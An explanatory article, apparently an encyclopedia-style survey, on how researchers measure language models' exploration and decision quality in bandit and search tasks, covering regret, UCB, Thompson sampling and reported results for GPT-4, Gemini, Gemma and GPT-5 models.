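# Testing the decision quality of language models in bandit and sequential choice tasks

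## Bandit problems, regret and the causes of a poor score

A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs the chooser does not know. In each round the chooser picks one option, or "arm", and sees its reward, but not what the other arms would have paid. The name plays on "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, dates the name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush ran learning experiments on mice in a T-shaped maze. To run a similar test on people, they commissioned a machine with two levers, each with its own hidden payoffs. William R. Thompson had already described the problem in a 1933 paper on medical trials, because he thought it was cruel to assign treatments blindly while evidence about the drugs was coming in. Companies now use bandit algorithms to choose news items, advertisements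 and prices.

Researchers also use bandit problems to test large language models. The problems are small, experimenters can run them many times, and mathematicians have already worked out good strategies to compare a model against. Bandits and related sequential tasks can show whether a model explores enough, learns from feedback, and abandons a failing course of action even after investing heavily in it. However, a model can score poorly for several reasons, and the score alone does not identify which.

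### How a language model plays

Later experimenters have borrowed the setup that Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) used in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. The model receives a prompt that describes the situation (a set of buttons to press, for example, or advertisements to show to visitors), the number of rounds, the history so far and the format of the answer. It replies with the name of one button. A program reads the name, draws a reward of 1 or 0 using that button's reward probability, adds the result to the history and sends the prompt again. A game of 100 rounds therefore takes 100 separate queries. The model itself does not change between queries, so each time it has to work out what it can about the buttons from the prompt.

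The history can be a raw list with one entry per round, or a summary that gives the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm. *EVOLvE* (2024) treats the raw list as the obvious baseline and says that the best agent using a summary should do as well in the long run as the best agent with the full list. Counts and averages meet that standard in a bandit whose average rewards stay fixed. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves that the order of the rounds makes no difference to what a learner should conclude, so when rewards are 1 or 0, an ideal learner needs only the counts and averages. A summary also saves a language model much of the counting.

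### Regret

The usual score is regret, the expected reward that a player loses by comparison with someone who pulls the best arm every time. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, and aₜ for the arm that the player chooses in round t. Over a horizon of T rounds, Slivkins defines regret as

R(T) = Σ [μ(best) − μ(aₜ)], summed over t = 1, 2, …, T.

The formula uses the arms' mean payouts rather than the payouts the player receives, so pulling a bad arm adds the same regret whether or not the player gets lucky, and pulling the best arm adds none. This removes some of the noise from the score, but some remains because early luck still affects which arms the player chooses later.

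Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and another does so with probability 0.4. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.2 to regret, so regret over 100 rounds lies between 0 and 20, and a player who picks arms by coin toss has an expected regret of 10. This range depends on the arms and the number of rounds, which makes raw regret hard to compare across tasks. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) divides regret by the largest value possible in the task, which puts every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives the coin-tosser an expected score of 0.5.

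Total regret can keep rising throughout the game, but according to *EVOLvE*, a good agent's average regret per round should tend to zero. Such an agent makes poor choices less and less often. An agent that settles on the wrong arm incurs the same regret every round, so its average does not tend to zero.

### What a pull is worth beyond its reward

Lattimore and Szepesvári introduce the central difficulty with the example of a player who has pulled each of two levers, or arms, five times. The left arm has paid $4 on average and the right arm $2, but the whole difference comes from a single $10 payout. With ten pulls left, the player must decide whether to exploit, which means choosing the arm that looks best so far, or explore, which means choosing an arm to learn about it.

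A smaller game, with two rounds and two arms, can be solved exactly. The player knows that one arm always pays 0.5. The other pays 1 or 0, and the player considers every probability of success between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). If the player takes the known arm first, they learn nothing about the other arm, so the second round is also worth 0.5 and the total is 1.0.

Trying the unknown arm first also earns 0.5 on average, but the player now has a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a success raises the arm's expected payoff to 2/3 and a failure lowers it to 1/3. After a success the player stays with the arm. After a failure the player retreats to the known arm and its 0.5. The expected total is

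0.5 + (½ × 2/3) + (½ × 0.5) = 1.083.

The additional 0.083 comes entirely from the chance to act on what the first pull revealed. If the known arm pays 0.55, exploring first looks like a loss but still comes out slightly ahead, at 1.108 against 1.10. The two choices break even when the known arm pays 5/9, or about 0.556. In a game of three rounds the break-even payoff rises to 13/22, about 0.591, because there is more time to use the information. With a single round left it is exactly 0.5, and exploring has no value. A player who has lost track of how many rounds remain therefore cannot judge how much to explore.

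### Greedy play and two better rules

The greedy policy tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the best average so far. If the arms again have means 0.6 and 0.4, the better arm returns 0 on its first pull with probability 0.4 and the worse arm returns 1 with probability 0.4, so both happen in 0.16 of games. In those games, the better arm's average is 0, while the worse arm's average stays above 0 because it has already returned a 1, so the greedy policy never pulls the better arm again. Over 100 rounds, it pulls the worse arm 99 times at a regret of 0.2 each, for a total of 19.8 out of a possible 20.

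The policy can also settle on the worse arm when both arms return 0 at first. If it breaks ties at random, it then stays with whichever arm first gives a reward, which is the worse arm in four out of ten such games. A longer trial period makes this error rarer but doesn't rule it out. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that greedy play can lock on to a wrong arm after any number n of initial samples, with a probability that may shrink only as slowly as 1/√n. The error persists because the policy stops collecting the evidence that would correct it.

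UCB, short for upper confidence bound, repairs this with a bonus for arms that the player has tried less often. In round t it gives each arm the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the player has pulled that arm, and it picks the arm with the highest score. The bonus shrinks with every pull of the arm and creeps upwards while the arm lies idle. After the misleading start that ruins greedy play, UCB goes back to the better arm by round seven at the latest, even if the worse arm has paid out every single time.

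Slivkins gives this bonus as the original version, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues use √(1/n), a heuristic with a good record in practice. The choice of bonus can change which arm UCB picks. For example, if after 100 rounds one arm has averaged 0.60 over 80 pulls and another 0.45 over 20, their scores under the original formula are 0.94 and 1.13, so UCB picks the second arm. With the smaller bonus the scores are 0.71 and 0.67, and UCB picks the first. Two experimenters who both compare a model with "UCB" may therefore be holding it to rather different standards.

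Thompson sampling, the method of the 1933 paper, explores through random draws. The player keeps a posterior for each arm's mean reward, which is the probability distribution obtained by combining prior beliefs with the evidence using Bayes' rule. In each round, the player draws one mean for every arm from these posteriors and pulls the arm with the highest draw. For rewards of 1 and 0 and a uniform prior, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, which a computer can sample quickly. An arm with few pulls has a wide posterior, so it sometimes produces a high draw. In the misleading start above, the neglected better arm has a one-in-six chance of being pulled in the next round.

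Thompson sampling depends on its prior. In most statistical work, enough data will correct a poor prior. But Lattimore and Szepesvári warn that in a bandit, a player whose prior underrates an arm may never pull it, and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake. This matters for language models because they start the task with expectations from their training.

### The best possible learner

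UCB and Thompson sampling are good rules with mathematical guarantees, but neither is exactly optimal for a given prior and number of rounds. Dynamic programming finds the optimal policy, called the Bayes-optimal policy, by working backwards from the last round. In that round, new information can no longer improve a later choice, so the best choice under any tally of successes and failures is the arm with the highest expected reward. One round earlier, each arm is worth its expected reward now plus the average value of the tallies it could lead to. The calculation repeats this step until it reaches the first round. The two-round game above is the smallest case in which the result of one choice can inform another.

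The number of possible tallies grows rapidly with the number of arms. With two unknown arms and 100 rounds, there are about 4.4 million tallies in which the player still has a choice to make, which a computer can handle easily, but with five arms there are about 43 trillion. This helps explain why experimenters so often use UCB or Thompson sampling as the reference policy, the decision rule against which they score an agent.

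The Gittins index is a shortcut for games without a fixed end in which each round's reward counts for a constant fraction of the reward in the round before. It is a number computed for each arm from that arm's record alone, and always pulling the arm with the highest index is exactly optimal. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains it as a comparison between each uncertain option and an equivalent certain one. The break-even payoffs of 0.556 and 0.591 above come from such comparisons. In an undiscounted game with a known last round, following the index is still sensible but not guaranteed to be optimal.

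Scully and Terenin also show why a player who looks only one step ahead can fall short. In their example, the player holds an open box worth 10 and may open either or both of two closed boxes for 1 each. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. The player keeps the contents of only one box at the end. Looking one step ahead favours the first box, which offers an average net gain of 1, against 0.6 for the second. But opening the first box, and then the second if the first is empty, yields 11.3 on average, while the reverse order yields 11.4. The indices are 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so they give the right order without a search through the possible sequences. The gap is small here, but Scully and Terenin report that it can be arbitrarily large in other versions of the problem.

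### Regret that no learner can avoid

Regret is how much less a player earns on average than one who knows the best arm from the start, which no learner does. In the two-round game, a player who knew the unknown arm's true mean would pull it whenever it exceeded 0.5 and would earn 1.25 on average. The optimal learner earns 1.083, so a regret of 0.167 is unavoidable. A player who never leaves the known arm earns 1.0 and has a regret of 0.25. Only the 0.083 above the optimal learner's regret can count against that player.

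In long games also, positive regret is not a sign of a bad decision, even if it keeps growing. Slivkins proves that for every bandit algorithm there is some set of K arms on which its expected regret over T rounds is at least on the order of √(KT). UCB and Thompson sampling come close to this limit. The limit exists because a player needs on the order of 1/ε² pulls of each arm to tell apart two arms whose means differ by ε, and the pulls of the worse arm earn less reward in the meantime. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pulls needed.

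Lattimore and Szepesvári define regret so that it can be measured relative to any policy, so excess regret is simply regret relative to the optimal learner. That learner must see only what the agent sees. Otherwise, the comparison again penalizes the agent for lacking information it was never given.

Excess regret is also meaningful only as an average over many problems. An agent that always presses the first button has no regret in a game where that button is the best, and it beats the optimal learner there. Its weakness appears when the experimenter varies which button is best from game to game. The optimal learner is optimal only for a particular prior. A model whose choices would be reasonable if most buttons were poor may lose reward in a test where most are good.

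### Four causes of excess regret

An agent may misread the rules or the goal. A model might take a hint about exploring as an order to press every button equally often, or suppose that its job is to find the best button rather than to collect reward. Finding the best button is the goal in best-arm identification, a variant of the bandit that Slivkins describes, in which the player names the best arm at the end and the rewards along the way don't count. Alternating between the arms until the last round is a very good plan in that variant, but it gives up a lot of reward in an ordinary bandit.

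A model can also score poorly because it draws the wrong inference from the evidence. Suppose one button has given a reward on 12 of 20 presses and another on 7 of 10. A model that compares the totals will prefer the first button, although its average is lower, at 0.6 against 0.7. A model may instead compute both averages correctly but treat them as far more reliable than they are.

An agent with sound beliefs can still have a poor rule for turning them into choices. Greedy play is one such rule because it ignores the information a pull could provide. Picking at random is a worse one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that a model might also work out good probabilities for choosing among the arms but fail to draw from them correctly.

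The remaining cause, invalid output, hardly arises for classical algorithms, which act on the arms directly. A language model has to act through text, and *DORA Explorer* (2026) lists malformed replies and errors in reading them among the resulting problems. How much these problems lower the score depends partly on how the experimenter handles them. If a model always names the better of the 0.6 and 0.4 arms, but one reply in ten is unreadable, the expected loss over 100 rounds is 1.0 when the program substitutes a random arm, 6.0 when it records no reward for those rounds, and zero when it asks the model again until it gets a readable answer.

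Very different faults can produce the same score. Suppose two agents play the 0.6 and 0.4 arms for 100 rounds. One thinks it must play both arms equally, so it plays each 50 times. The other understands the game and soon correctly identifies the better arm, but still picks at random. Both have an expected regret of 10. Stating the rules more clearly would fix only the first agent's play. Asking the agents what the task requires would distinguish them, but asking which arm pays better might not, since both could answer correctly.

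Behaviour that looks greedy is even harder to interpret. In the two-round game with a known arm that pays 0.55, an agent might take the known arm first for different reasons. It may believe that only one round remains. It may be certain, without good reason, that the unknown arm pays exactly 0.5. Or it may have correct beliefs but ignore the second round. We can't identify the reason from the choice alone, and in the first two cases the agent chooses optimally given its beliefs.

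Experimenters can narrow down the cause of a poor score by changing one part of the task and seeing how the score changes. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose several of their prompt variations for this purpose. A summary of the history should help a model that makes arithmetic errors. Letting the model state probabilities, from which a program then draws the arm, should help one that cannot randomise. These tests do not always identify the cause. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a summary might also help because the model had not realised it should summarise the history, rather than because its arithmetic was poor.

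## GPT-4 on a five-armed bandit

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested three models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a compressed version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. All three are long out of date, but the results still matter because later experimenters adopted both the setup and the ways of counting failures.

The main game has five buttons and lasts 100 rounds. One button pays out with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this the hard instance, and luck can easily make a worse button look as good as the best one or better. After ten presses of each button, which take up half the game, a given 0.4 button has a strictly better record than the 0.6 button in about 13% of games and an equal record in another 12%. An easier version has four buttons, one with a probability of 0.75 and three with 0.25.

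### The prompts

Each prompt combines five two-way choices. The story involves either buttons or advertisements, the instructions are neutral or include a hint about exploring, and the history is a raw list or a summary. The model either names one button or gives probabilities for a program to draw from. It either answers at once or first writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought. These choices make 32 designs. The basic prompt uses buttons, neutral instructions, a raw list, one named button and no chain of thought.

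The hint in the advertising story is a short passage on the need to balance exploration and exploitation, but in the sample prompt for the buttons story it is only an opening statement that the model is "a bandit algorithm".

The experimenters also varied the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. At 0 the model always gives its most likely answer, so any exploring has to be deliberate. For GPT-4, they added a "reinforced" prompt that repeats the request to reason at the end, because a request in the opening instructions alone did not reliably produce reasoning.

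GPT-3.5 played 20 games with each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, which took about 200,000 queries. GPT-4 was slower and roughly ten times as expensive, so on the hard instance it played only ten games with each of ten combinations. *DORA Explorer* describes the outcome as one success among 32 prompt designs, but GPT-4, the only model that succeeded, was not tested with most of them.

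### Counting failures

Krishnamurthy and colleagues define a suffix failure as a game in which the model never picks the best arm from round t to the end. They usually set t at the halfway point, so a 100-round game counts as a failure if the model never picks the best arm in the second half. The suffix failure frequency is the share of games that fail this way.

A second statistic, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call MinFrac, detects the opposite fault, in which a model keeps spreading its choices and never settles. It is the share of a game's rounds that went to the least-used arm, averaged over games. They multiply it by the number of arms, K, so that perfectly even play scores 1. A high value is good early in a game, but it should fall as the player learns which arms are poor. A value that stays well above those of algorithms that perform well indicates what they call a uniform-like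 failure.

GreedyFrac, the third statistic, is the share of rounds in which the model picks an arm with the highest average reward so far. The greedy policy scores 1 by definition.

A suffix failure is not always a mistake, because exploring loses value as the last round approaches, and even an ideal learner will sometimes give up on a good button that started badly. The count should therefore be compared with those of competent players. On the hard instance, Thompson sampling had suffix failures in 1% of games and UCB in 2%, while the greedy policy had them in 48%.

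The table gives the results for 100 rounds of the hard instance. Each GPT-4 row covers ten games with the buttons story at temperature 0, while the three algorithms played 1,000 games each. Krishnamurthy and colleagues rescale reward so that the average score is 0 for always pressing a 0.4 button and 1 for always pressing the best button.

| Player | Median reward | Suffix failures | K × MinFrac | Greedy rounds |
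|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy policy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic + hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Basic + summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| Basic + reasoning | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic + probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Hint, summary, reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
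| Hint, summary, reasoning, probabilities | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 | 49% |
| Hint, summary, reinforced reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of five games out of ten. Its MinFrac score of 0.03 is lower than that of the greedy policy, which presses every button at least once. This score means that the least-used button received 0.6 presses per game on average, so in at least three of the ten games GPT-4 left at least one button untried.

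None of the four additions fixed this by itself. The hint, the summary and the request for reasoning each left suffix failures in at least half the games. Asking for probabilities removed them, but GPT-4 then spread its presses too evenly. In a longer, 200-round test, its MinFrac score stayed flat while those of UCB and Thompson sampling fell, and it earned much less reward than they did. The probabilities GPT-4 gave were evidently too close to equal, since a program made the random draws and an inability to pick at random could not have been the only problem.

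GPT-4 avoided both kinds of failure only in the last row. That row differs from the hint, summary and reasoning row only by the reminder at the end of the prompt, yet suffix failures fell from 30% to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. For example, with a summary and no reasoning, GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 had suffix failures in 85% of games.

Most of this would not have shown up in the easier game. GPT-4 had no suffix failures there with any of the nine combinations in the buttons story, although it played only three games with each. Even the greedy policy had a median reward of 0.92, above UCB's 0.88. Krishnamurthy and colleagues use this to explain why GPT-4 had done well at bandits in SmartPlay, a benchmark that compares models with people. SmartPlay's bandit game was also easy, with two arms and a gap of 0.6.

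### Why reward ranked the prompts wrongly

On reward alone, the basic prompt beats Thompson sampling, with a median of 0.63 against 0.47. The one prompt that explored successfully only matches Thompson sampling.

Some of this is noise. The lead of 0.16 on the rescaled measure amounts to about three extra payouts in 100 rounds, while luck alone typically moves the total for a single game by about five, so ten games are too few to measure the difference reliably. Ten games are enough to detect a difference in suffix failures, because the rates are so far apart. A player with UCB's failure rate of 2% would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing in five or more games out of ten.

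The median can also mislead. GPT-4's games with the basic prompt fall into two groups. In some it finds the best button quickly and stays there, and in the others it hardly presses it. When the groups are equally large, the median falls between them, and one lucky game can move it a long way. The median also doesn't reflect how bad the worst games are. Over 200 rounds, the greedy policy had a median reward of 0.60, against 0.59 for Thompson sampling, even though it never pressed the best button in the second half of 47% of its games. The greedy policy's figures come from 1,000 games, so they contain little noise.

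A longer game gives a more accurate ranking. Thompson sampling gives up reward early on to learn about the buttons, but it loses less per round as the game goes on. A player stuck on a 0.4 button keeps losing 0.2 every round. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt for 500 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix failures in more than 60% of 20 games and earned clearly less than UCB and Thompson sampling.

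Small samples also weaken the evidence for the successful prompt, since a prompt that fails in 15% of games would still show no failures in ten games about one time in five. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore reran it for 40 games of 200 rounds and compared it with a version that gave the raw list instead of the summary. The frequencies they report correspond to one suffix failure with the summary and five without it. Five is far more than UCB's failure rate would produce, so the raw-list version does seem to have a real fault. But if both prompts had the same failure rate, the summary would still come out ahead by this much or more about one time in ten, so the evidence that GPT-4 needed the summary is only suggestive.

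### Judging one round at a time

Full games are expensive because each round requires another query. A cheaper test, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried with GPT-3.5, is to show the model a ready-made history and ask for only the next choice. They generated 50 histories of 30 rounds from each of three sources (random play, UCB and Thompson sampling) and recorded how often each player chose the arm with the highest average reward and how often it chose the least-tried arm.

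The answers depended heavily on which policy had produced the history. UCB picked the least-tried arm in 46% of the random histories but in only 9% of those it had generated itself. In a random history, an arm may have few presses by chance, and UCB's bonus favours it. In one of UCB's own histories, an arm usually has few presses because it did badly, and its bonus often isn't yet large enough to make up for its low average reward.

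In the one-round test, GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt chose the least-tried arm in 24% to 30% of cases, well within UCB's range, but in full games the same prompt led to suffix failures half the time. A single choice can look reasonable even when the same tendency, repeated for 100 rounds, leads to failure. In a full game, the model's choices also determine what evidence it sees next. A model that chooses one arm 30 times in a row creates a history that neither UCB nor random play would be likely to produce, so the one-round test doesn't show how the model would respond to that history.

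### What a summary repairs

Besides sparing the model arithmetic and perhaps prompting it to compare the buttons, a summary shortens a long list that the model might misread.

GPT-4's greedy rounds, those in which it chose the button with the best average, help separate these effects from any change in strategy. With the basic prompt, only 52% of its rounds were greedy. It often left a button untried and stuck with buttons that had worse records, so wide exploration does not explain the low figure. Adding only the summary raised the figure to 99%, but GPT-4 still had suffix failures in six games out of ten, compared with five with the basic prompt. The summary seems to have corrected GPT-4's use of the evidence but left it with a poor strategy, almost exactly the greedy policy. Only the version with the hint and reinforced reasoning also changed the strategy, lowering the share of greedy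 rounds to 69%, between the shares for Thompson sampling and UCB.

This still doesn't separate weak arithmetic from weak reading. A prompt that lists each button's number of presses and total payout could do so, because it would shorten the history but leave the division to the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Park and co-workers got good play from GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same hard instance by giving them a history of importance-weighted losses. Each observed loss is divided by the probability with which the player chose that arm, so that a rarely tried arm doesn't look better than it is just because it has built up little total loss. Without the weighting, GPT-4 chose too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures.

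*EVOLvE*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, uses a larger set of tasks called BanditBench. Sixteen are ordinary bandits, one for each combination of two reward types (win-or-lose and continuous), two levels of difficulty, two numbers of arms (5 and 20) and two kinds of label (meaningless video codes and names of clothes). Two more are contextual bandits, in which the best choice changes with the situation. In these, the model recommends films to a series of users, and the rewards come from real film ratings.

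The experimenters gave four Google models the history in different forms. One version included the two components of UCB for each arm, the average reward and the exploration bonus. A model given this version can play exactly as UCB does by adding the two numbers for each arm and choosing the arm with the largest total. *EVOLvE* scores each contestant by its win rate, the percentage of comparisons with other contestants in which it earned significantly more reward.

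| Ordinary bandits, win rate | Raw list | Summary | UCB components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 7.6% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 10.5% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.7% | 34.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

UCB won 90.6% of its comparisons. The summary helped the two Gemini models, but the components did no better than the summary, so the models' difficulty was probably not in calculating the bonus. Even when given the bonus, Pro did far worse than UCB, although only one addition per arm remained. One reason may be that the sample prompts label the two numbers but don't include an instruction to add them. A model could also work out the right choice and then make a greedy one. The two small Gemma models did worse with the components than with the raw list, so the extra numbers may have made the task harder for them.

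The averages over the 16 tasks don't show that the components helped Pro with both five and 20 arms but helped Flash only with 20. Flash's win rate fell from 33.6% to 26.6% with five arms and rose from 21.9% to 37.9% with 20. The gains were much larger for film recommendations, where Flash went from 0% to 46.4% and Pro from 7.1% to 64.3%. A model gains more from having a program do the inference when the inference is harder, and in this task the components come from a regression on the users' tastes, which would be very hard for a model to carry out by reading a list.

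In the win-or-lose tasks in *EVOLvE*, Pro with a good summary at first explored about as broadly as UCB, with a scaled MinFrac of 79% after 100 rounds against UCB's 82%. In a game with 20 arms, this means about four pulls of the least-used arm. By round 1,000 the figure had fallen to 10.5%, or about five pulls, so Pro had almost stopped returning to that arm. Four win-or-lose results provide very little evidence about an arm, and Pro gave only 23.5% of its pulls to the best one, compared with 65% for UCB. Flash barely explored and gave the best arm 10.7% of its pulls. Pro seems to have sampled every arm in one brief phase and then settled on a choice the data could not yet support. Its total amount of exploration was not the main problem.

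*EVOLvE* also tries to separate players that are still learning from players that have stopped. It fits each player's total regret after T rounds with the curve

regret(T) = λ₁ (log T)^α / Δ + βT + λ₂,

where Δ is the gap between the two best arms, and the fit chooses α, β, λ₁ and λ₂. The β term measures regret that continues at the same rate forever. For example, a player that ends up stuck on the wrong arm in half its games, at a gap of 0.2, loses 0.1 per round on average, so its β is 0.1. The logarithmic term describes the slow growth that UCB and Thompson sampling achieve. Between rounds 100 and 1,000, log T grows by half, while βT grows tenfold.

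With a summary or with UCB's components, Pro's curve was close to logarithmic. The Gemma models' curves stayed linear with almost any kind of help, and fewer models reached a β of zero on the harder tasks. These fits describe only the rounds that the models played. With α = 5, the logarithmic term grows by a factor of 7.6 between rounds 100 and 1,000, not much less than the factor of 10 for linear growth, so a good player needs a small α as well as a β of zero.

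Training helped more than any of the prompts. After further training on raw lists of games that UCB had played, Flash reached a win rate of 65.6% from raw lists alone, higher than Pro's best result. Its earlier win rate of 27.7% was therefore not due to a fixed inability to use a long history. The training may have taught it to read the lists better, to explore better, or both.

### Search without noise

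Bandit rewards are noisy, so a model can explore enough and still misjudge the evidence. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using three search tasks in which each query returns an exact value. The score is the best value the model has found by the end. A poor result only uses up a query, so the model gives up no immediate reward by exploring and has much less reason to stay with what it knows.

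In HillSearch the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by naming numbers between 0 and 10 and learning the height at each. The curve has seven broad, low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. In TreeSearch the model opens the nodes of a tree one at a time, starting next to the root. Some branches offer good values early and then stop improving, while others start low and end high. In MaxSatSearch the model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions they satisfy. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition on four variables, and no other condition involves those four, so satisfying more of the other conditions gives no clue to it.

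JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with simple programs a few lines long. The HillSearch program uses 80% of its queries on points scattered across the range and the rest near the best point found. The MaxSatSearch program tries random settings for half the budget and then changes one variable at a time. A random setting has a 1/16 chance of satisfying the repeated condition, so 24 random tries out of a budget of 48 succeed at least once about 79% of the time. The TreeSearch program opens nodes at random but favours those that follow high values.

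The following scores are averages over at least 40 runs with a budget of 48 queries, as a fraction of the best possible value.

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
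| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The simple programs beat every model on every task. GPT-5 mini scored lower on HillSearch and TreeSearch with more reasoning. A larger query budget did not reliably raise scores. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on HillSearch with 36 queries and 0.72 with 48. In the failed games that JafariRaviz and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-7B kept querying points near an early hill, or followed one branch of the tree to the bottom whether or not it was improving.

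Two features of the test limit what it shows about the strongest models. GPT-5 ran only at its minimal reasoning setting. The comparison programs also came from the people who designed the traps, so some of the gap may reflect their knowledge of the tasks. Scattering 80% of the queries, for example, is a very good way to find a narrow peak among broad hills.

A further experiment avoids the second problem because it compares the models with themselves. JafariRaviz and colleagues split the 48 queries among several independent runs and kept the best result. An ideal player would gain nothing from this, since it could make the same queries in one run and remember the earlier answers. Yet GPT-5's score on TreeSearch rose from 0.63 with one run to 0.94 with four. GPT-5 nano with medium reasoning went from 0.48 to 0.96 on HillSearch, almost matching the simple program. Most scores rose, though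 a few fell, including GPT-5's on MaxSatSearch.

Splitting the query budget into shorter runs helps when a model wastes the later part of a long run. Suppose it succeeds 40% of the time with 48 queries and 30% of the time with 24. At least one of two 24-query runs would succeed 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the time. Restarting makes the model pick a new starting point, which it seldom does by itself. This pattern probably comes from poor choices about where to look next. Misreading the feedback is an unlikely cause, since each query returns an exact number.

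Summaries raised scores here too, though JafariRaviz and colleagues tested them only on Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing the history with a summary six times during the game raised the model's HillSearch score from 0.33 to 0.62. The summaries shortened the history, but they also gave advice on strategy by listing the parts of the range that the model had not searched and prompting it to consider whether it was stuck near a local peak. We therefore cannot tell from the improvement whether the model had trouble with its memory or with its plan.

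### GPT-5 with two arms

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the bandit test to a newer model. An agent passes each arithmetic question to one of two helpers, which answer correctly with probability 0.6 and 0.5. In each of 50 rounds, the agent sees both helpers' past performance and how often it has used each. GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small Qwen2.5-7B each played 30 games.

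All three models tended to use one helper for nearly the whole game, which was the better helper in many games and the worse one in many others. UCB mostly shifted towards the better helper. The models had a record of each helper's results and the number of times they had used it, so trouble reading a long history probably doesn't explain why they stayed with one helper.

The game is too short for us to conclude much from the models' wrong final choices. Even after 25 questions to each, the worse helper would have the better record about one time in five. Staying with the worse helper for all 50 rounds gives only five fewer correct answers on average. An ideal learner might also settle early, because few rounds remain to benefit from more testing. The stronger evidence is that the models committed within the first few rounds, when they had almost no information. But UCB is not optimal for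 a 50-round game, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of this early commitment was a mistake.

*DORA Explorer* shows how suffix failures can arise without any learning. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B had suffix failures in 90% of its 20 games of 500 rounds, against 1.1% for UCB. Its average regret was exactly 90 out of a possible 100, and it chose the best arm exactly 10% of the time. These numbers are consistent with the model pressing one button throughout each game and happening to pick the best one in two of the 20. Raising the temperature to 1.5 eliminated the suffix failures and cut regret to 34.6, still about twice UCB's 17.6. The failure rate alone would not distinguish this model, which seems to have ignored its results, from a greedy player, which responds to them.

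GPT-5 dates from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the later GPT-5.5 on a synthetic probabilistic reasoning task. In the three-dimensional version, the model had a regret of 0.029 without reasoning and 0.005 with a medium amount. Exploration may improve more slowly. In *Semantic Bandits*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried on average no more than three of five plainly labelled arms in its first nine rounds. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found that extended reasoning improved models' use of evidence much more than their gathering of it.

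## Models that compute the right choice and make another

Gemini 1.5 Pro played poorly in *EVOLvE* even with UCB's components in the prompt, which raised the possibility that a model can work out the right choice and then make a different one. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, which first appeared in April 2025. They also studied two other faults, trying too few arms and copying earlier choices.

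They tested Google's open Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters, on BanditBench games with up to 20 buttons and 50 rounds. Each button's mean reward came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in the main setting each press added noise with the same standard deviation. The model received a raw list of past rounds, wrote brief reasoning and named a button.

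### How many buttons the models tried

Schmied and colleagues define action coverage as the share of arms that a model has tried at least once. With ten arms, average coverage over 64 games was 40% for the 2B model and 65% for the 9B and 27B models. Without written reasoning, it was about 25% for all three. With 20 arms, the largest models reached only 45%. Coverage stopped growing after about ten rounds, even in games of 100 rounds. The 27B model tried more arms when they were labelled with numbers instead of colour names, reaching almost 90% coverage with ten arms.

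Schmied and colleagues call this fault greediness because the models kept choosing the best of the few arms they had tried. The models explored even less than the greedy policy, which tries every arm once.

A player who finds a good button early gains little by testing the rest, so low coverage is not always a fault. Suppose one press revealed a button's mean exactly and the player knew how the means were distributed. The optimal player would test new buttons until the best one so far passed a threshold, which falls from about 1.5 to 1.3 as testing continues. Over 50 rounds, this player would try on average about seven buttons out of ten, or ten out of 20, which is close to the coverage of the larger models. Full coverage is therefore the wrong standard, but the match does not show that the models stopped for good reasons, since they faced noisy rewards and did not know the distribution.

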